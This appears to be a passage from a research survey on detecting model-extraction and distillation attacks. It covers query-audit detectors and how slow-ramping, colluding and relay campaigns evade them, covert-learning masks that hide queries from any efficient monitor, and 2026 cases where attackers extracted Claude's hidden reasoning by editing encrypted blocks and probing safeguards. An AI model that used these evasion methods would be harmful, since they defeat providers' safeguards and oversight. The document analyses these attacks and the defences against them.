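| Maths questions rewritten to sound like users | 4.4 | About 0% |
| Real prompts, half of them about maths | 2.2 | Up to 4% |

The campaigns that evaded every detector achieved at most 42% of the undisguised campaign's gain. They lacked enough prompts that were both useful and believable. Another small model rewrote 5,000 maths problems in the style of WildChat users, but only 7.9% passed a classifier that separated the rewrites from real prompts. The best hidden campaign reused the most believable rewrites and had about as much variety as 151 distinct questions.

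This estimate of how much attackers lose by hiding rests on one small student model, one benchmark and two random seeds. The hidden campaigns' gains were 4 to 18 extra correct answers out of 400. The answers used to train the student came from datasets and old chat logs, not from a live model. The model that rewrote the questions had only 1.5 billion parameters. Today's leading models could probably imitate users much better, so attackers would lose less by hiding.

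Attackers can sometimes disguise their queries without weakening the attack. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a student model that already had some skill at maths, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900. Mixing in natural prompts made no measurable difference, probably because the student was mainly learning how to format its answers. An attacker who wants to bring out an ability the student already has can therefore keep the campaign both small and disguised.

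Detection can also come too late to prevent much copying. The detectors usually caught the undisguised maths campaign at the end of its first week, but by then the student had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 queries. False alarms also add up when the test is repeated weekly, and about a quarter of innocent test runs produced at least one within 16 weeks. Under a stricter rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, the two-scale test took three weeks to flag the campaign, by which time the student had gained 12.7 points.

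### When a campaign becomes part of the baseline

All of these thresholds depend on past traffic, so a patient attacker can affect them by increasing the campaign's volume gradually. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew over eight weeks before reaching full size. On the untouched weeks, its effect on detection was severe:

| Detector | Campaign starts at full size | Campaign grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
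| Two-scale | 80% | 2% |
| Hollowed | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-outlier | 89% | 0% |

A longer history doesn't prevent this. If a provider has 1,000 past windows and allows false alarms in 1% of them, about ten of those windows may score above the threshold. Once 11 windows contain high-scoring attack traffic, the attack's scores determine the threshold.

A provider could keep an old, clean set of traffic as a fixed reference. On the development weeks, this raised the two-scale test's detection rate for the slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2% because ordinary traffic had changed since the reference was collected. Khilar considers slow growth the most serious threat to the detectors and did not find a good defence. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* recommends keeping fixed references alongside the updated ones and checking how the thresholds change.

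### A few colluders among thousands of users

The 50 colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. To see how detection changes with scale, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations and kept the campaign the same size:

| Accounts | Colluders' share | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
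| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

The detectors failed because they selected an innocent group, not because the colluders became less distinctive as the population grew. When Khilar gave the two-scale test the correct list of colluders, their score was above the threshold at every population size.

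The multi-outlier detector seems to solve this by examining many groups, but Khilar set its thresholds on the same innocent windows used for testing, which a real provider could not do. With thresholds from past traffic, its false-alarm rate was at best 5%, and it caught only 3% to 10% of padded campaigns. Khilar found no detector with both an acceptable false-alarm rate and a good detection rate at colluder shares of 2.5% or below. Pooling accounts from different weeks probably also made the task too easy, because those accounts don't share the same deadlines and news.

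Dividing the traffic into smaller windows didn't help. When each window contained only one colluder, every detector failed in all 352 tests. Khilar's main tests also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, which patient attackers are especially likely to use.

The hollowed comparison is much more useful when a provider already knows some of the colluders, for example from shared payment details. When given 30% of the colluders, it identified 96% to 100% of them all in populations of up to 10,000 accounts. Khilar assumed for this test that the provider knew how many colluders there were, and again used thresholds that a real provider could not set.

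### Relays of real users' requests

A relay forwards its customers' requests to the model through accounts it controls, and can keep the answers. It therefore has an almost unlimited supply of useful and believable prompts, which Khilar's hidden campaigns lacked. Khilar cites a relay, reported by Anthropic, whose accounts averaged about six requests a day.

If a relay account's queries follow the same statistical pattern as those of ordinary users, the α/π limit applies and no monitor that sees only queries can tell the two apart. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so we don't know whether real ones match ordinary users this closely. A relay may mix several people's conversations in one account, so that a question about tax law interrupts a discussion of a school essay. It may also forward only its more valuable requests. A monitor might be able to detect either habit.

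### What the timing of requests adds

Providers also know when each request arrives and when its answer ends. A follow-up by Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses these times to find accounts that the same software controls. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for one answer before sending its next request. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one falls idle, another soon starts. The total activity is much steadier than that of 40 independent customers. Khilar measures this with

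R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

For independent customers, R is about 1. If each program is busy for a share p of the time and chooses among M accounts at random, R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M). With 40 accounts and programs that are busy 80% of the time, R is 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.2.

Timing works well for finding the rest of a group once another alarm has identified some of its accounts. Khilar added simulated groups to three hours of logs from a public AI service with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. Given a fifth of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of traffic, the method ranked a random member of the group above a random outsider at least 94% of the time. This held for three kinds of campaign, but also for an innocent company that spread its work over several accounts, because timing can show that accounts share software but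 not why they do.

With no known accounts to start from, the search failed to find the simulated campaign in all three hours. It did find a real group of 46 accounts with almost identical numbers of requests, and a later analysis found another of 56. Khilar couldn't tell whether either group was doing anything wrong.

An attacker can also remove the timing signal by making each account behave like an independent customer. In Khilar's simulations, this reduced the attacker's speed by about 40% when quotas were tight and they could run only a few programs at once. With generous quotas, it had almost no effect on speed.

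### Slowing accounts down at random

A provider can run an experiment instead of relying on past traffic. Khilar proposes choosing a flagged group and a separate set of accounts to watch, then tossing a coin each week for 12 weeks. When the coin lands heads, the provider slows down service to the flagged group. If both sets belong to one campaign, the watched accounts may take over the delayed work, which would increase their traffic on the suspicious topic that week or the next.

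The provider compares the watched accounts' traffic in throttled and normal weeks, then repeats the calculation for every other schedule that the coins could have produced. There are 4,094 possible schedules, excluding all heads and all tails. If only 20 of them give a difference at least as large as the real one, the probability of getting such a result by chance is 20/4,094, or about 0.5%. Trends and homework deadlines don't invalidate this calculation because they are unrelated to the coin tosses, and an attacker can't corrupt it by slowly changing the baseline.

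In simulations with WildChat traffic, the test gave one false alarm in 120 runs at a 1% threshold. When the flagged group contained about half of the colluders, the test detected every campaign that moved its delayed work to other accounts. It didn't detect campaigns that dropped the delayed work, but they lost 40% of their output. The test had nothing to detect when the flagged group already contained all the colluders.

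The experiment takes almost three months, and Khilar estimates that the provider would throttle between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. A team that shares a queue of work can also trigger a false alarm, because colleagues take over when some accounts slow down. When Khilar simulated an innocent team of 20 accounts and throttled half of them, the test wrongly detected a coordinated campaign in 82% to 98% of runs.

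## Can an attack be provably invisible to a query audit?

Better engineering might fix many of the failures described so far, but some attacks may escape every possible detector. Researchers first studied this kind of limit in statistical databases, such as a census, which release figures about groups of people but are meant to keep each person's record secret.

For databases, "query auditing" has a slightly different meaning. An auditor checks whether the answers, taken together, would reveal a secret, regardless of whether the queries look unusual.

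### Two permitted sums and one salary

Suppose a company lets its staff look up the total salary of any group of at least five people. Someone requests the total for all ten people in the legal department and gets £520,000. They then request the total for legal staff who joined before 2026 and get £455,000. If they know that only Priya joined later, they can work out that she earns £65,000, even though both queries obeyed the rule.

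An auditor with a record of past queries can prevent this. Each query becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each person it includes. With Priya last, the two rows differ by

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The auditor refuses a new sum if combining it with earlier sums would isolate one person. For salaries, which can be almost any number, ordinary linear algebra is enough to check this quickly. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov contrasts this online auditing with offline auditing, which finds a breach only after it has happened.

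### When a refusal reveals the answer

Refusing a query can itself leak information. Suppose the database also reports maximum salaries, and a user learns that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Cara is £90,000. The user then asks for the highest salary of Ana and Ben alone. If the answer is £90,000, it doesn't determine anyone's salary, so the auditor allows it. If the answer is lower, Cara must earn £90,000, so the auditor refuses. Because the auditor refuses only in that case, the refusal also reveals Cara's salary.

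Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim first presented a solution, simulatable auditing, in 2005 and set it out in *Denials leak information* (2013). The auditor must decide using only the queries and the answers already given, not the true answer to the new query. The user could work out the same decision alone, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the example, a simulatable auditor always refuses to give the maximum for Ana and Ben, because an answer below £90,000 is possible. This protects Cara, but it also blocks the query when the answer would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes another method that avoids leaks through refusals and handles mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other statistics.

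Blacklight's refusals leak information in the same way. A detector that used only a customer's own queries and public settings would be simulatable, but an attacker could then run a copy offline and adjust the queries until they all passed.

### Two limits on database auditing

Exact auditing can be computationally hard. If the secrets are yes-or-no facts, such as whether each person has a disease, deciding whether a list of answered sums reveals anybody's value is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Linear algebra alone is not enough, because the auditor must also use the fact that every value is 0 or 1. For instance, a sum of 3 over three people reveals all three values.

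The owner could instead answer every query slightly inaccurately. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that small errors give very little protection. In their setting, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and the owner adds errors much smaller than √n to every count. The attack has two steps:

1. The attacker requests counts for roughly n log² n groups, choosing each group by tossing a coin for every person.
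2. The attacker searches for a list of bits that fits all the answers to within the permitted error.

Any list that fits the answers must be nearly correct. If it were wrong about a sizeable share of the people, its count for a typical random group would be off by about √n. The owner's errors are too small to explain such a gap, so the list would almost certainly have conflicted with at least one answer.

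For 10,000 people, √n is 100 and n log² n is about 1.8 million (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors). Errors of a few people in counts of a few thousand therefore wouldn't protect the database from an attacker with enough queries. No query singles anybody out. The attacker can choose every group before seeing any answers, so a check for follow-up queries would detect none.

### Limiting the leak whatever the queries look like

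These results pushed researchers towards differential privacy, which limits what the answers can reveal without trying to recognise bad queries. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* explains that differential privacy addresses the problem of publishing accurate statistics without exposing individuals, a problem that remains even when an organisation fully controls who can access its data and how they use it.

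A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing Priya's record raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. An attacker therefore learns little about Priya, whatever they ask or already know.

The protection comes from adding random noise to each total. If the company capped salaries at £200,000 and wanted ε = 1, the noise would typically average about £200,000 in size. This would make the legal department's total useless, but it would hardly matter in a total for a million people.

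The guarantee weakens with each answer because the values of ε add up. Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 give a combined ε of up to 5, at which one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. The owner has to stop answering once the total reaches a chosen budget. This resembles a query limit, but the owner can calculate how much privacy it provides.

A machine-learning provider can avoid the running budget by training the model with differential privacy, which uses the budget once, during training. The finished model's answers then can't reveal more about a training record than the guarantee allows, no matter how many queries people send or how many accounts they use. This makes differential privacy much better suited than auditing to preventing the reconstruction of training data, although the warfarin study shows how much it can reduce accuracy. The provider also has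 to define a record sensibly. If a face-recognition model learned from 50 photographs of each person, a guarantee for each photograph would protect the person much less than a guarantee for all 50 together.

Differential privacy doesn't stop model extraction, because an attacker can copy what a model does without learning much about any one training record. Providers who want a guarantee against copying need a different defence.

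### What a provable defence against extraction would have to do

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, examined whether monitoring could provide that guarantee. An observational defence, roughly, tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. PRADA and the MMD audit are both examples. Karchmer defines two properties that a good one should have:

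- It is complete if benign clients can use the model freely.
- It is sound if it catches malicious clients and stops them from copying the model.

There is good reason to hope for both, because some models are much easier to copy with carefully chosen queries than with random ones. For example, a model might have 100 on-off inputs but depend on only a hidden handful of them. It computes their parity, outputting 1 if an odd number of the hidden inputs are on and 0 otherwise, but it occasionally gives the wrong answer at random. An attacker can switch on one input at a time, repeating each query a few times to guard against wrong answers, and quickly find the hidden inputs. With random inputs, finding them becomes a famously hard problem as the number of inputs grows.

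If a defence could force every client to behave like someone sending random inputs, the difficulty of learning from random examples would protect the model. Karchmer shows that complete and sound defences would give provable security in this way. A monitor would easily notice queries that switch on one input at a time, so an attacker using them would need a way to disguise them.

### How covert learning disguises a query

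*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) presents a way to make an attack provably invisible to a query audit, partly with legitimate uses in mind. A drug company, for example, may want an outside laboratory to test molecules without discovering what the company is learning from the results. The client hides each real query under a mask made from random queries.

For example, a model might take six on/off inputs and output 1 when exactly one of inputs 1 and 4 is on. The attacker doesn't know this rule and wants the model's output for 100000, which would show whether input 1 matters. Combining two strings here means writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

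| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Send a random query | 011110 | 1 |
| Send another random query | 101101 | 0 |
| Combine the two to make a mask | 110011 | 1, worked out without asking |
| Combine the mask with the real query, 100000 | 010011 | Not sent |
| Flip a random bit, here the third, and send | 011011 | 0 |

The attacker combines the last answer, 0, with the mask's output, 1, and gets 1, so input 1 matters. The provider has seen three random-looking strings and never received 100000.

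Without the flipped bit, a monitor could use linear algebra to look for earlier queries that add up to the mask. With enough random flips, this search becomes the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), which also protects the 100-input model from random queries. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm can solve LPN, or even distinguish the noisy combinations from pure randomness, once the strings are long enough. In the six-input example, the strings are so short that a monitor could try every combination.

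The flips also reduce the attacker's accuracy. If the random flip had hit input 1 or input 4, the decoded answer would have been wrong. The attacker needs enough flips to evade the monitor but few enough that the decoded answers remain useful.

Canetti and Karchmer require a covert learning algorithm to meet two conditions. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's copy of the model must have an error within ε of the lowest that the chosen type of copy can achieve. (This ε is an error tolerance, unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) Second, an efficient simulator that receives only random examples of the model's behaviour must be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. The observer therefore learns nothing from the real record that it couldn't have learned from random examples.

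### Which models the method can copy

Canetti and Karchmer built covert algorithms for noisy parities and for functions that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. The number of tests in such a tree grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs.

The decision-tree attack relies on a stronger version of the LPN assumption, in which even some algorithms much slower than polynomial time can't solve LPN. The attack uses masked queries to find small groups of inputs whose parity is correlated with the model's output, then predicts the output from a weighted vote of those parities. The attacker can't decode individual answers reliably, but the errors average out over many queries.

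The method works only for parities of a few inputs, at most about the logarithm of the total number of inputs. If the mask flips each bit with probability 10%, each input in a parity multiplies the signal by 0.8. A parity of five inputs therefore keeps 33% of its signal, while a parity of 50 keeps about 0.0014%. The number of queries needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the signal, so an attacker would need billions of queries to detect the parity of 50.

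### Why an efficient monitor can't catch it

Karchmer proved that, if the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that satisfies even a basic form of completeness can guarantee soundness for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees.

The proof is by contradiction. If a monitor rejected the covert attacker noticeably more often than benign clients who send random inputs, it would be an efficient way to tell masked queries from random ones, which the LPN assumption rules out. The monitor's detection rate can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by only a negligible amount. If it wrongly blocks 1% of benign clients, and the attack would work 95% of the time without a monitor, the attacker still succeeds at least about 94% of the time.

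The attacker doesn't need to know which monitor the provider uses, because no statistic that is feasible to compute would help the provider. Khilar's law-matching limit requires a campaign's queries to have the same distribution as an innocent group's, but Karchmer's result requires only that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

A provider might instead tamper with the answers, as in the defences that return random labels to suspicious accounts. Canetti and Karchmer have a version of covert learning that handles tampering. The attacker starts with some examples whose correct answers they already know, and randomly alternates between learning rounds and test rounds that check the answers against those examples. The monitor can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't corrupt only the learning rounds. The attacker either gets a good copy or notices the tampering and stops.

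Randomly changing some answers for all users doesn't provide a general guarantee either. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) shows that, for models with two possible outputs, an attacker can overcome this defence with only a logarithmic factor more queries. Without the defence, copying a model that separates two classes with a flat boundary takes about d log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of input features and ε is the error the attacker will accept. For 100 features and a 1% error, that is about 460 queries, ignoring constant factors.

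### How far the theorem reaches

Karchmer's theorem rules out a general guarantee for one family of models, but it doesn't show that real attacks are invisible. Many are detectable. For example, Khilar's detectors caught undisguised campaigns in most weeks.

The main restriction is that ordinary traffic must resemble the masked queries, which in the decision-tree attack imitate uniformly random strings of bits. Customers rarely send such strings. A model that sorts survey respondents would receive combinations such as a retired 19-year-old, and an image classifier would receive static. An audit that compared these queries with real traffic should flag them easily. Karchmer extended covert learning to some other distributions, but only those in which each input varies independently of the rest, and only for models that depend on a logarithmic number of inputs. Real data often fails the independence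 condition, since age is related to retirement, and neighbouring pixels or words are related to each other.

The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes how the resources an attack needs grow but doesn't give the number of queries needed to copy a particular model. Making masks takes extra queries. In the algorithm for noisy parities, the attacker first requests n random examples for a model with n inputs. A query limit might therefore stop an attack that an audit can't recognise, if honest customers can accept the limit.

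*OML* (2024), a proposal for giving people access to models while keeping their owners in control, derives such a limit. To resist extraction, the owner must keep the number of random queries it answers below

c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the allowed chance of failure and c is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. Staying below the limit is necessary but may not be enough, because chosen queries can reveal more than random ones. *OML* also proves that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries.

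Decision trees matter in practice. The survey models that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked on BigML were decision trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* presents algorithms that provably make perfect copies of tree-based models, including random forests. But these results are about efficient copying, and a method that copies a model perfectly isn't necessarily covert.

No published work seems to extend Karchmer's theorem to neural networks or embedding models. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) studies a version of covert learning in which the learner divides the queries among several servers so that no single server sees them all. This doesn't fit a provider that sees every query. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) extends covert learning to quantum data. It mentions that covert learning can fool efficient detectors of model stealing, but doesn't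 extend that result to neural networks.

The gap is not very reassuring for providers of neural networks. Canetti and Karchmer point out that covert learning is meaningful only when random examples are not enough to learn the model. If ordinary queries are enough to make a useful copy, as downloaded photographs were for Knockoff Nets, the attacker doesn't need to disguise its queries.

None of these theorems deals directly with model inversion. An attacker who covertly copied a decision tree could still invert the copy offline, and the queries used to make it would have looked random to the provider. If the provider had trained the original tree with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee would also cover the copy, because the attacker made it entirely from the original's answers.

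## What have providers learned from monitoring queries in real services?

The attacks companies have caught in real services are much cruder than covert learning, but far larger than any in the laboratory tests. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the US government described campaigns to distil large language models, some of them involving millions of requests and answers. None of these disclosures describes model inversion or an attack on an embedding service.

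Most of the campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes out before its final answer. Reasoning is valuable for training another model, so providers usually hide it and show customers a summary.

### How the companies noticed

In February, Anthropic attributed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A typical query asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A single request like that is harmless, but it was unusual for variations to arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A query audit is designed to find this kind of pattern, but it must pool traffic from many accounts to do so.

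Anthropic also relied heavily on evidence from outside the queries. DeepSeek's accounts, which had over 150,000 exchanges, shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Moonshot's campaign, with over 3.4 million exchanges, used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced it through request metadata (the technical details attached to a request), which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, from metadata and network infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Khilar's experiments deliberately left out this kind of evidence.

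Anthropic gave no start dates for these campaigns. It caught MiniMax's while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Google's is the only case in which the provider reports noticing the attack immediately. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that told the Gemini model to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google reports that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Real-time recognition is plausible because an instruction repeated in every prompt is easy to search for, although 100,000 prompts is a lot for an attack that Google had already recognised. Google may have let the attack continue while returning less useful answers, since it mentions defences that can make a copied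 model worse.

OpenAI seems to have taken longer. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the earliest activity OpenAI observed to the first week of July. The campaign could therefore have lasted up to nearly three months before OpenAI stopped it.

### Busy accounts and quiet ones

By September, Anthropic was describing much larger campaigns. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. This should be among the easiest attack traffic to detect. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the MMD audit caught every window in which just 5% of the queries came from an attacker using a fixed template.

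It's not clear why the total still got so high. Anthropic may have recognised the prompt late and then searched its old logs for it, or recognised it early but been unable to keep the accounts out. An earlier count doesn't settle this. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic had previously accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. If both counts are complete, Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day over the following eight weeks. This is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but the first count may also have been much too low.

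The September figures also show how hard each account was working, which matters for any defence that examines accounts one by one. The last column is calculated from Anthropic's totals:

| Operator | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | Ten days | About 280 |
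| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | Just under 6 |

(The Zhipu figure assumes that all of the exchanges went through the 273 accounts.)

In the relay that Khilar cites, Moonshot forwarded its Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A rate limit might inconvenience Alibaba or Zhipu, but it would not stop this relay, because plenty of honest customers send more than six requests a day.

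Anthropic caught this relay even though its prompts came from real users, which can make a relay impossible to detect from queries alone. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how it did this, but it generally uses metadata and other signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell access to the model, and then works out which organisation is behind them. Most of the relay's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so account and network evidence probably mattered more than the text of the requests.

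Some of the other traffic would also have looked ordinary. Zhipu used Claude to clean training data and grade other models' outputs, and Xiaomi used it to tidy transcripts and judge answers. Honest companies routinely do this sort of work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly benign data processing, in which a language model refines material the customer already has.

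### What attackers did when providers blocked them

Bans had limited effect on the largest campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services work for several companies. One proxy network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A White House memo, reported by ASIS International, alleges that Chinese campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection.

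The US government has seen the same behaviour at several companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes attackers who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They spread requests over the developers' own APIs, cloud companies and resellers, so no single company sees the whole campaign. They also test the quality of the answers to find out whether a provider has tampered with them.

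This last habit could weaken one of the advisory's main recommendations, that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An attacker who checks the answers may notice the changes, much as Canetti and Karchmer's covert learner does with its test rounds. Altering answers could still make copying more expensive.

The agencies also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs would pick out heavy users like Alibaba's accounts, but probably not a relay account that sends six requests a day. Their other recommendation, that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see, is more promising against a campaign spread across all of them.

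Some attackers test a provider's defences before a larger campaign. One company that Anthropic doesn't name sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Feng and colleagues' attacker does much the same to image detectors, learning from rejections how to avoid the next one.

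Strong safeguards sometimes make an attacker give up on a model. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and stopped after the safeguards spoiled its attempts. It then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

### Anthropic's October defences

The best result in these disclosures came in October, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens (words or fragments of words) that distillers extract, which Anthropic puts at "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

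Much of the new system limits what Claude reveals to anyone, rather than monitoring queries. Claude's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer can't read but sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Attackers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the block by editing the earlier part of the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a related method. They saved the reference to Claude's reasoning, started a new session and had Claude turn the reference back into text.

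Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains the fix. The API now returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On several recent models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, so an attacker can't easily carry old transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

These limits work even if the provider doesn't recognise the attacker, so spreading the work slowly across 10,000 accounts doesn't evade them. However, their coverage is incomplete. The check on edited conversations applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other recent models it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, so attackers who hold or steal older accounts can avoid it.

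The second part of the system does examine requests. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article about the October post. It has stopped requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write the reasoning inside particular tags. The classifier differs from a query audit because it looks for a forbidden kind of request. Anthropic said in February that it had also built tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts, but it gave no detection rates.

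The remaining measures apply to accounts. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. It reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after their attack began. It also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

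Anthropic credits the 10- to 100-fold fall to the system as a whole, so we can't tell from the figure how much the classifier or the bans achieved. The limits on what Claude reveals probably caused much of the fall, since reasoning tokens are what they withhold. The figure also depends on Anthropic identifying the distillers. If some of them moved to accounts that it hasn't identified, what they collected would be missing from the new total and the fall would look larger than it was.

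Extracting less reasoning also doesn't proportionally reduce the ability copied. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that attackers who continue training after distillation can gain as much from easily obtained data as from the full hidden reasoning.

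As of September, Anthropic had not observed any distillation attempts against its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. The restricted access may be the reason, but so far nobody has tested it with a serious campaign.

### What honest customers pay

Anthropic's classifier has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to 许. This is low for a single request, but programs that use language models send many. If a programming assistant makes 200 requests to finish a task, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, about 18% of tasks will hit at least one false alarm. In practice, the errors will fall mostly on the few customers whose work resembles extraction.

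Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, as long as that safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers also pay it when their requests are wrongly blocked. The charge for one such request is small, but the customer gets nothing in return.

The limits on reasoning also cause trouble for the many legitimate programs that edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it or to change which tools the model can use. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits, but developers have to update their software to use them. Until then, they can drop the affected reasoning, but this may make Claude produce considerably more text and so raise the bill.

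许 reports that Anthropic also gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider makes more money in the short run by doing nothing about them.

A wrongful ban is much more serious than a blocked request, and a low error rate per request doesn't guarantee a low one per account. The only example in these sources is an unverified, anonymous Hacker News post from 24 November, described in KIberblick's German article *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026). The writer claimed that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise, although the company trained no models. They suspected that Anthropic had mistaken their regression tests for an attack. Software teams rerun these standard sets of requests after each change to check that nothing has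 broken. The writer never published Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. Another user in the discussion reported that Claude's safeguards had flagged harmless work on tax forms as "reasoning extraction".

The suspicion is at least plausible. In regression tests, a program automatically sends many similar requests and stores every answer. Khilar's detectors couldn't distinguish innocent benchmark runs from attacks.

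Several people in the discussion suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key, the password that its software uses to reach Claude. If so, the alarm could have correctly flagged the traffic even though the company hadn't sent it. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use stolen keys, so a provider that bans the account behind an attack will sometimes ban a victim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that it is particularly hard to discourage illicit distillation without discouraging legitimate uses.

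### Campaigns missing from the counts

The disclosures cover only campaigns that somebody caught. Nobody knows how many others there were, so the disclosures can't provide a detection rate, however many millions of exchanges they cover. They may also give a misleading picture of attackers, because a fixed prompt and shared payment methods are easy to find, and a distiller who avoided both would be less likely to appear in any company's report.

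Some distillers never need to query the model themselves. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from the apps and routing services that logged them. MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect users' conversations. In both cases, the provider may find nothing unusual in the queries, because they come from real users, who may not know that anyone is keeping the answers.

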